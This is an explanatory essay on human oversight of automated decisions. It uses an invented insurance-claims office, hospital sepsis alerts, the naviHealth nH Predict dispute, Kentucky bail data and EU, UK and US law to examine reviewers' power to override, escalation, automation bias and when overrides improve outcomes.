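# Human oversight of AI decisions: override authority, escalation and feedback into training

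## Automated decisions and the people who check them

Human oversight of AI decisions means assigning people to watch an automated system and giving them the means to step in when it goes wrong. Insurers, hospitals, banks, welfare agencies and software companies all use some form of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds when it makes harms fewer and milder. How well it works depends largely on whether frontline staff can overrule the system, how cases reach a person, and what developers do with staff corrections when they retrain the model.

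In an invented example, an insurance company uses a model to decide household claims. One morning a reviewer named Ruth opens a refusal letter that is due to go out at five o'clock. The customer had claimed the cost of repairing a burst pipe. The policy began on 20 March, and the plumber's invoice is dated 03/04. The system read this in the American order, as 4 March, and refused the claim because the damage seemed to predate the policy. Ruth can see that the invoice means 3 April, because the plumber works in Leeds and the customer's photographs of the soaked ceiling are stamped 2 April.

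What happens next depends more on the office's rules than on Ruth's ability to spot the error. If she may change the decision herself, the customer gets the money. If she needs a supervisor's signature, the claim joins a queue and the letter may go out first. If she pays the claim without noting why, the developers will later see that a refusal became a payment, but they won't be able to tell whether she was correcting a misread date or making a goodwill payment to a loyal customer.

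The office makes 10,000 automated decisions a day. Of these, 300 are wrong, meaning that a careful person with all the facts would have decided differently. Some of the wrong decisions refuse valid claims, and others pay invalid ones. Twenty reviewers check the decisions. If the work is shared evenly, each reviewer gets 500 decisions, 15 of them wrong, or about 32 correct decisions for every wrong one. A real office would have to estimate the number of wrong decisions.

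### From claim to retraining

Ruth meets the claim in the middle of its journey. People can step in earlier and later too, with different effects.

| Stage | What happens in the claims office | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer sends a form, an invoice and photographs, and software turns them into data | Staff correct a misread field or ask for a missing document |
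| Model output | The model gives the claim a score for how likely it is to be valid, and a threshold turns the score into payment or refusal | Managers move the threshold, or have the system hand over claims that score close to it |
| Review | A reviewer compares the decision with the file | The reviewer accepts the decision, changes it or passes it on |
| Action | The office sends the letter or the money | A supervisor holds back the day's letters or halts the system |
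| Outcome | The customer accepts the decision or complains, and an auditor may look at the file | Staff reverse the decision and try to repair the harm |
| Retraining | Developers train the next version of the model on past claims and corrections | Developers choose which records to use and how to read them |

In the burst-pipe case, software misread a date at the input stage, and no one noticed the error until review. Ruth's correction fixes that one payment but does not change the software that misread the date.

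Corrections also take more work at the later stages in the table. Correcting this refusal before five o'clock takes a few minutes. A week later, it requires an apology and a second letter, and the customer may have borrowed money to pay the plumber. For this reason, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, treats the time before an output takes effect as the critical window in its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Some errors are never discovered afterwards, because a customer who believes a wrong refusal does not write back, and the file looks the same as one for a correct refusal.

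Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a system designer looks across many cases for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance, and eventually retrains the model. They also add a compliance layer, where an officer might use patients' reports to order the retraining. The radiologist can contribute to both real-time and systemic oversight by overriding one output and reporting the pattern to the people who maintain the system. Ruth can do the same if somebody reads what she writes.

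### Checking before, during or after the action

Under *approval before each action*, the system takes no action until a person approves it. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, often work this way, asking the user's permission before they continue. Delay is fairly safe under this arrangement, because if no reviewer gets to the burst-pipe claim today, no wrong letter goes out today. But the whole office can work only as fast as its reviewers, so customers with valid claims have to wait like everyone else.

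*Supervision with power to interrupt* reverses the default, so the system acts unless someone stops it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a factory robot that assists a human worker and might need a stop button. In the claims office, letters and payments would go out all day while a supervisor watched a dashboard, ready to freeze every refusal that depended on a date. This suits fast systems, but an error that nobody notices goes through. The supervisor also needs enough time to act. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person may fail to press the button if the chance to overwrite an output lasts a split second.

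*Review after a complaint* starts when somebody objects to a decision that has already taken effect. Its advantage over the other two is that the complaint adds information, such as when the customer's pipe burst. But people who receive money they were not owed seldom write in, and some people with valid claims give up. Complaints staff therefore see an unrepresentative selection of the 300 errors. An office can partly correct for this by having staff check a sample of finished decisions. However, as the EDPS notes, sampling is also retrospective, and the harm may already have happened.

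Nothing stops an office from mixing these. It might require approval for large refusals, supervise the rest, and hear complaints about everything.

### Overriding, escalating and relying

An *override* happens when a person replaces or stops an automated system's decision or recommendation. Ruth's payment would be one. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to override them, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks this duty down into questions for employers. *Override authority* is the power to make an override take effect. This power may depend on someone else's approval, and a reviewer who can only recommend a change for a manager to confirm has little of it.

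*Escalation* means passing a case to a person, or from one person to another with more authority or expertise. If Ruth suspects that an invoice is forged and sends it to the fraud team, she escalates it. In a *deferral*, the system itself escalates a case instead of deciding it. The EDPS describes a welfare system that ought to alert an official, and if necessary transfer control, when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. It also warns against assuming that systems will defer, because one without an explicit mechanism for doing so can register high uncertainty and still decide the case.

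One reason to involve people is that a reviewer may have *private information*, meaning facts that the system lacks. A nurse can see how a patient looks, and Ruth may have spoken to the customer on the phone. The photographs of the ceiling were not private information, because they were in the file and a better model could have used them.

People can lean on a system too heavily. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system despite available evidence that it is wrong, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it in much the same way. It leads to two errors of reliance, which Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, calls errors of omission and commission:

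- In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the system raised no flag. The model passes an invoice that the customer has already claimed for once, and the reviewer lets the payment go.
- In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong flag, without checking it against other information or in spite of that information. The system marks the burst pipe as earlier than the policy, and the reviewer confirms the refusal with the photographs a click away.

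Both errors also occur in more ordinary settings than a cockpit. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) applies the distinction to software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A doctor makes an omission error by missing a harmful drug because no warning appeared, and a commission error by withholding a safe drug because of a false warning.

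Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that following a wrong output counts as automation bias only if evidence available to the person contradicted it. They call the bias weak when the person never consults that evidence, and strong when the person knows of it and follows the system anyway. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. This exclusion is sensible and useful in practice, because the remedies differ. A reviewer who trusts the model too much may need training. If she had no time to open the photographs, training will not help, and the office needs more reviewers or fewer cases.

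The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more accurate than they are, especially after seeing it err. The name comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Suppose that Ruth catches one misread date and spends the rest of the week overturning every refusal that involves a date, even though most of those refusals were right.

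Reviewers can miss wrong decisions or override right ones, so an office needs more than one number to judge them by. The *detection rate* is the share of the system's wrong decisions that reviewers override. A *mistaken override* is an override of a decision that was right. The *override rate* is the share of all reviewed decisions that reviewers override, and it is the easiest of these to collect and the least informative. Suppose the office reviews all 10,000 decisions the system makes each day, 300 of which are wrong. On Monday the reviewers override 200 decisions, 150 of them wrong and 50 right. The override rate is 2 per cent, the detection rate is 50 per cent, and the day ends with 200 errors, made up of the 150 that reviewers missed and the 50 that they introduced. On Tuesday they again override 200 decisions, but only 30 of those were wrong. The override rate is still 2 per cent,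 but the detection rate has fallen to 10 per cent and the day ends with 440 errors, more than the 300 the system would have made without review. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that tests of people who work with AI should likewise measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

### The case for letting staff override freely

The strongest form of the argument for human oversight is that staff who can override a decision without approval can stop an error before the decision letter goes out, and developers learn from each correction where the model fails.

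The second job may well be worth more than the first. Suppose misread dates cause 40 of the day's 300 errors. Ruth's override helps one customer. If her note leads the developers to fix the date reading, that prevents all 40 errors on every later day, including those no reviewer would have caught. Because the corrections come from live cases, they can also expose failures nobody thought to test for. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that developers cannot list every possible failure of an AI agent in advance, because they build agents to be flexible. They also trace how the "human in the loop" came to combine several roles: preventing harm, from aviation; authorising actions, from autonomous weapons; and supplying training data, from machine learning. They doubt that current AI agents leave people able to perform these roles well.

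In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks whether operators can halt an entire system without risk of reprisal, whether the organisation records and analyses all overrides, and whether user feedback goes into retraining. A steady flow of corrections, even useful ones, can also be a sign that the model went into service too early. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the EDPS regards it as unfit for use until its makers have dealt with the risks.

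The argument holds only under certain conditions, and the burst-pipe claim shows how easily one of them can fail.

Ruth has to be able to see the error. According to Gaube and colleagues, this means the information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. Ruth needed to have the photographs in the file, look at the date stamp, and know that a plumber in Leeds writes the day first.

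Ruth also has to be free to act. Sterz and colleagues call this causal power and distinguish it from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. They add that the overseer must want to reduce the risk. An office discourages this if it rewards Ruth for the number of files she closes.

A reviewer who checks 500 decisions in an eight-hour day also has just under a minute for each, even without breaks. Comparing an invoice with a set of photographs and a policy document takes longer than that, so Ruth can do it for some claims only if she hurries through others.

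Finally, she has to leave a record that someone else can interpret. "Changed to pay" is nearly useless to a developer, while "invoice date is 3 April, day first" identifies the fault. This requirement can conflict with her freedom to act. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they think they can't justify changing it. A reviewer who correctly suspects that a refusal is wrong could easily leave it in place if overriding it means filling in a long form.

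## What gives a worker real power to override

A worker's handbook may allow her to change any AI decision, but she may still let a refusal stand when she thinks it is wrong. Her real power to override also depends on how long an override takes, what her manager does when she gets one wrong, and who can cancel it afterwards.

### When an override is worth the trouble

Suppose Ruth reads a refusal and puts the probability that it is wrong at *p*. Let *B* stand for what she gains from a right override, such as the satisfaction of paying someone who deserves it or a good word from her manager. *D* is what she loses from a mistaken override, and *c* is the cost of overriding at all, for instance ten minutes with a form. If she overrides, she gains *B* with probability *p*, loses *D* with probability 1 − *p*, and pays *c* either way. That is worth it to her when

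*pB* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *c* > 0,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*D* + *c*) / (*B* + *D*).

The units are arbitrary, because only the ratios matter. Here are four sets of working conditions, with invented values:

| Working conditions | *B* | *D* | *c* | Ruth overrides when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She changes decisions herself | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| She needs a supervisor's approval | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.60 |
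| She faces discipline for mistakes | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0.60 |
| She needs approval and faces discipline | 10 | 15 | 4 | 0.76 |

Ruth has the same skill and the same file in every row. In the first row, she changes some refusals she thinks are probably right. In the last, she lets letters go out even when she thinks the odds are three to one that they are wrong.

Whether a lower threshold is better depends on how much harm each error does. If refusing a valid claim does twice as much harm as paying an invalid one, one third is the right threshold for the office as well as for Ruth. If the two errors are equally harmful, the office would want one half, and in the first row Ruth pays too many invalid claims.

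Ruth can avoid the penalty *D* by being right, but she bears the cost *c* on every override. Once *c* is as large as *B*, the threshold reaches 1 and she leaves the decision alone even when she is certain it is wrong. A long form can therefore deter good overrides that a strict manager's penalty would not.

Workers don't actually calculate this, and in practice *B*, *D* and *c* have no common unit. The formula is more useful for predicting whether a new rule will raise or lower the number of overrides than for predicting the number itself.

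### Sepsis alerts at two hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and many US hospitals run software that flags patients who may have it. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure it was wrong because she thought the algorithm had not accounted for the leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, Beebe said she needed a doctor's approval to overrule the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this carried a risk of infection and could add to his costs, and the test was negative.

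The hospital gave the Journal a different account of its rules. It said that it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that it disciplines nurses for overriding an algorithm only when they do something "blatantly against standards of care". It also said that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use her judgment and contact the physician, so even by the hospital's account an override takes some effort.

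Both accounts may be sincere. Beebe could act only on what she believed *c* and *D* to be, and by her account both were high. A hospital that wants nurses to overrule alerts has to make sure they know what will happen to them if they do.

The negative result does not settle whether the patient should have been tested. If one flagged patient in five has sepsis, testing all five may well be worthwhile, even though four will test negative. The relevant *p* for Beebe was the probability that this patient should not have been tested, which is lower than the probability that he did not have sepsis.

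National Nurses United, a trade union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses about such conflicts. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 24 per cent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17 per cent said they could override the algorithm, 31 per cent said they could not, and 34 per cent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. These last figures are weak evidence of how common each rule is, because they come from only about 250 nurses and the union campaigns on this issue, but they show that many nurses believe they lack the power to override.

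In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, describes refusing an order based on a sepsis alert. An elderly woman had arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

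Hart's *p* was high and the possible harm was severe, so the formula would predict an override even at considerable risk to himself. But he lacked some of the power he needed, because a nurse can decline to give fluids but cannot prescribe dopamine. The patient still needed treatment, and she got it because someone with more authority happened to be within earshot. The hospital would not comment on the case and said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

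Nurses can also gain power over a tool as a group. Beebe represented her union at UC Davis when the hospital planned to try BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs and raises alerts. The union's contract let her demand a formal discussion with management before the trial began. Beebe told Scientific American that leaders had few clear answers to the nurses' questions. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. It did not attribute the decision to the nurses' objections, so the episode shows only that staff could raise them before anyone had to disobey an alert.

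### The one per cent target at naviHealth

The best-documented dispute over whether workers have real power to override software concerns naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The company manages care after a hospital stay for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient with six million earlier patients in a database.

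Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health-news outlet STAT obtained internal documents on how managers used those estimates. Their articles, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, describe a target for case managers, the clinicians who follow patients through rehabilitation. In 2022 the company expected them to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1 per cent.

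The company calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients, so 10 patients with a projected total of 100 days could stay no more than 101. One case manager told the reporters of having 27 patients on the list. If the algorithm projected 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days and the 1 per cent margin about four and a half. One patient who needed an extra week of antibiotics would exceed that margin. The 2023 target counted short stays, so the case manager could still meet it, but only if other patients left early.

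In the formula, such a target raises *c*, because every extra day counts against the case manager, even if the patient plainly needed it. Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for failing to meet performance goals, which included length of stay and paperwork deadlines. UnitedHealth replied that the target is based on company-wide data and is one of several measures, and that supervisors look for the reasons when an employee misses it. It also said it was false that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care.

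These same employees have considerable authority on paper. UnitedHealth Group says in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators may approve coverage but may not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who alone can refuse to pay. The company says that the directors judge each patient individually against Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict, but that coordinators use the tool to help set dates for reviewing a patient's stay.

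If that describes daily practice, frontline staff can approve care on their own and need a doctor's agreement only to deny it. But the former employees told STAT that medical reviewers turned down most of their requests for longer stays. In 2021, staff complained internally about refusals for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later said the company did not know of these complaints and trains reviewers to read the whole file.

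Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* that nH Predict took the place of doctors in refusing care. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

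In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. These could show what consequences staff faced for an override. The magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, left for later the question of whether the company uses nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, responded to the order by repeating the company's denial. In Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the spokesperson said that qualified physicians, "not AI", decide medical necessity.

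No court has yet decided whether the algorithm denied anyone care, and the case is still far from trial. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may move, because at a hearing on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable.

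Two widely cited figures do not settle the matter. The first is a "90 per cent error rate", which Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces to the complaint. It is the alleged share of appealed refusals that were overturned, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower. The second figure comes from a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth's managers and the software arrived together, the rise alone does not show how much each contributed.

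### Why following the system feels safe

A worker may defer to a system without any target or threat of discipline, simply because a recommendation changes who gets the blame. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of this. A judge deciding on bail can jail a defendant who would have behaved well, at cost *c*₁, or release one who goes on to offend or misses court, at cost *c*₂. Without a recommendation, the judge releases the defendant when the probability of trouble is no higher than

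*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Now an algorithm recommends jail. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and the defendant offends, the judge suffers an extra loss, Δ, for having gone against the advice. The cut-off for release falls to

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ).

This threshold is the same as Ruth's if *B* equals *c*₁, *D* equals *c*₂ + Δ and the cost of the form is left out. With *c*₁ at 10, *c*₂ at 5 and Δ at 10, the judge must think the advice to jail is at least 60 per cent likely to be wrong before overriding it, compared with 33 per cent if Δ were zero. The judge learns something from the recommendation in both cases, but the extra loss makes the judge follow it more than its information justifies and waste private information, such as how the defendant answered questions in court.

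*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of such an effect in Kentucky. Judges there already received a computed risk level (low, moderate or high) for defendants. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but the risk calculation stayed the same. Albright used a dataset of about 131,000 cases to compare those on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the change.

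The law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had used it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law, and adjusted the analysis for the rest. For cases near the cutoff, the recommendation alone raised the share of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.

Overriding the recommendation took a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", so *c* was close to zero. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the state's advice if a released defendant offended. In Ruth's formula, this protection lowers *B*, the gain from a right override, because a worker who leaves a wrong decision in place can say she followed the system. If *B* falls from 10 to 6 while *D* stays at 5 and *c* at 0, her threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.45.

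The Kentucky data show how judges decided but not why, so the explanation remains an inference. The result also doesn't mean the judges decided worse. Before the law, only 32 per cent of defendants received lenient bail, while the recommendation covered 90 per cent of cases, and the legislature wanted judges to release more people. A recommendation can move decisions in a direction its designers have good reasons to want. It becomes a problem when it is wrong in a particular case and the person who can see the error also has the most to lose by pointing it out.

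McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation, especially when its prediction is uncertain, so that the person has no default to go against. Their model also implies that if people are afraid to overrule one kind of advice, the system should give that advice less often. In the claims office, when the model's score falls near the threshold, the screen could show Ruth the policy dates and the invoice without the word "refuse". She would have slightly less information, but she could decide without having to overrule a recommendation.

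### A cord that anyone may pull

In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord, which lights a signal board called an andon and summons the team leader. Jeffrey Liker explains in *The Toyota Way* (2004) that the line keeps moving at first, and the team leader has until the car reaches the end of the work station to deal with the problem. If nobody does, that section of the line stops by default.

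The cord therefore combines an escalation with an override, and the worker's decision stands if no one answers. Beebe described the reverse, where the blood test went ahead if no doctor gave approval. Ruth's office also has to choose a default. If her supervisor is in a meeting at five o'clock, the refusal letter can either go out or wait, and that choice may matter more than whether the handbook requires a signature.

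At a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, the rule was never to stop the line. General Motors closed the plant, and it reopened in 1984 as a joint venture with Toyota. Many of the old workers came back, and now they could pull a cord to stop the line. Frank Langfitt's radio documentary *NUMMI* (2010) describes what this change meant to them.

Amazon adapted the idea for customer service. Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, two former executives, write in *Working Backwards* (2021) that agents who hear repeated complaints about a product can take it off sale themselves. The buttons for buying it disappear from the page until someone has investigated. If the agent is wrong, the company loses some sales for a while. Without this power, agents would have to keep taking calls about a defective product while the website sold more of them.

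Workers have real power to override only if they can use it without suffering for it. At Toyota, pulling the cord to stop the assembly line is supposed to start an inquiry into the defect. Patrick Conway, who ran the UnitedHealth unit that oversaw naviHealth, advocated Toyota's production system. STAT compared naviHealth's discharge timetable to an assembly line that staff had to stop to get patients more care. Former employees said that managers questioned whether people who did so repeatedly needed retraining.

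### Designs for approval

Requiring approval for overrides can reduce errors, because reviewers make mistakes too. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has required supervisors to approve certain overrides of its child-welfare tool, and the fashion retailer Zalando has filtered its staff's overrides. Suppose that Ruth and her colleagues propose 200 overrides, 150 right and 50 mistaken, as on the Monday described earlier. If all of them take effect, the day ends with 200 errors. If supervisors approve 90 per cent of the right overrides and only 20 per cent of the mistaken ones, 135 right and 10 mistaken overrides take effect, and the day ends with 175 errors, 25 fewer.

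That calculation assumes that reviewers keep proposing as many overrides as before. If the approval step discourages them from raising doubts, they might propose only 110 right overrides and 15 mistaken ones. The same supervisors would then approve 99 of the right ones and 3 of the mistaken ones, leaving 204 errors at the end of the day, slightly more than with no approval step. An office that checked only how well its supervisors judged requests would miss this loss, because reviewers never requested the missing overrides.

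How much an approval requirement discourages people depends on the approver. If supervisors reliably stop mistaken overrides, and nobody blames Ruth for asking, she no longer has to worry about *D*. Her threshold becomes *c*/*B*, which is 0.40 in the example, instead of 0.60. If supervisors reject half of all requests without reading them, she incurs *c* every time, but only half her overrides take effect. Her threshold becomes (*D* + 2*c*) / (*B* + *D*), or 0.87. The complaint that the naviHealth reviewer wasn't necessarily reading the notes describes this second kind of approval.

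An office can choose among three basic designs:

| Design | What happens to the burst-pipe claim | Effect on Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval first | The payment waits for a supervisor | She pays *c* on every override | Right overrides come late, or she never proposes them |
| Immediate effect, later review | Ruth pays the claim, and a colleague may check it next week | *c* is low, and *D* depends on how managers treat mistakes | Mistaken payments leave the office before anyone checks them |
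| Free authority towards the safer or reversible action | Ruth can hold the letter or pay a small sum herself, but needs approval for a large one | She can act alone in one direction | Errors in the other direction get less correction |

Requiring approval before an override makes sense when a mistaken override would do serious, irreversible damage and a competent approver can answer in time. A reviewer who wants to release a payment of £200,000 can wait an hour for a second opinion. For a £300 plumbing bill, the approval could easily cost more than the mistake it prevents.

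Letting overrides take effect immediately and reviewing them later suits frequent, modest decisions. But if auditors look only at overrides, a reviewer who never makes one never has to explain herself, and following the system becomes the safe choice again. The office can avoid this by also sampling decisions that reviewers left unchanged and asking the same questions about them.

One-way authority resembles the andon cord, since stopping a process is usually easier to undo than letting it run. UnitedHealth's description of its care coordinators follows the same principle. But people can disagree about which action is safer. In Hart's emergency room, the charge nurse thought it was safer to give fluids quickly, while Hart thought the fluids were the danger. One-way authority also leaves errors in the other direction uncorrected. If 100 of the claims office's 300 daily errors are payments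 on invalid claims, reviewers who can only turn refusals into payments will correct none of those 100 and may add more.

For the claims office, a mix of independent authority and required approval looks best. Any reviewer could hold any letter or payment for a day with only a short note explaining why. She could pay small claims herself, a sample of which would be checked later, and would need approval only for large payments. The hold has to block the letter automatically, because otherwise it would only let Ruth ask for help faster.

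### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly tried to secure the reviewer's formal authority. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

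None of this binds deployers of high-risk systems yet. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation. That regulation was published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and is in force (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and decisions on welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect.

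Even then, these articles won't cover many offices like Ruth's. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims for damage such as a burst pipe.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

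The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm". European data protection authorities ruled this out in 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The judgment is consistent with the evidence from Kentucky, where the recommendation affected the result even though a person made the final decision.

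In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, under which a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had already said in its AI guidance that reviewers must not just routinely apply the system's recommendation. It expects them to weigh the recommendation against all the available information and to have real influence on the outcome, including the authority and competence to go against the system.

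In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Under these rules, a human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

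Each of these definitions would exclude a reviewer who merely clicks "confirm", but they contain much less about *c* and *D*. An employer could train Ruth, show her the whole file, authorise her in writing to change any decision, and then mark her down for every minute she spends doing so. The EDPS checklist includes a question about reprisals, but it is advice to EU institutions, and employers elsewhere have no duty to follow it.

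### Can a right to override protect a bad system?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His first objection is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. His second objection is political. He argues that a promise of human oversight lets an agency adopt an algorithm the public would otherwise reject, and makes the frontline worker a convenient person to blame when the algorithm fails.

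Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that kind of decision and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives could then reject the plan.

Others draw a different lesson from similar evidence. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be involved not only to correct errors but also to take responsibility, slow a process down, or treat the people affected with dignity. On this view, lawmakers should say which role they want filled and give the person what it requires. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes treating them as democracies treat officials,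 with limited terms, collective decisions, a duty to give reasons, and outside scrutiny. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, including real causal power, can also serve as a reply, since an employer can check whether they are met before relying on a reviewer.

These replies answer Green's first objection better than his second. They show how oversight could improve, but an agency can cite a well-designed oversight role when it launches a system and then leave the role understaffed. Abandoning oversight rules doesn't solve the political problem either, because an agency that wants a flawed system might then run it with no one able to stop any of its decisions.

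Green's demand for evidence before launch is the most useful part of his proposal, and it doesn't require anyone to give up the right to override. The claims office could meet it by mixing known errors into a trial batch of files and counting how many its reviewers change under the real rules, forms, targets and supervisors. If they change few, the office can interview them about the errors they noticed but let pass.

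## Whether overrides improve decisions

A trial with planted errors measures how many wrong decisions reviewers catch, but not how many correct decisions they wrongly override, which can be the larger number.

### The break-even rate

Let *W* be the number of wrong decisions the system makes and *R* the number of right ones. Reviewers override a share *d* of the wrong decisions, which is the detection rate, and a share *m* of the right ones. If each error they correct would have done harm *a*, and each mistaken override does harm *b*, the net value of their overrides is

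*Wda* − *Rmb*.

In the claims office, *W* is 300 and *R* is 9,700. Suppose that reviewers catch half of the wrong decisions and mistakenly override 2 per cent of the right ones. They correct 150 errors and introduce 194, so the day's total rises from 300 errors to 344. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overrides help only when *m* is below 150/9,700, or about 1.5 per cent. Even a small rate of mistaken overrides can outweigh the corrections because there are about 32 right decisions for every wrong one.

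Unequal harms can reverse the verdict. Suppose that every override turns a refusal into a payment, and that refusing a valid claim does twice as much harm as paying an invalid one. The same 150 corrections then outweigh the 194 mistakes:

| Harm of an uncorrected error compared with a mistaken override | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net value | Overrides help if *m* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
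| Equal | 150 | 194 | −44 | 1.5% |
| Twice as great | 300 | 194 | +106 | 3.1% |
| Half as great | 150 | 388 | −238 | 0.8% |

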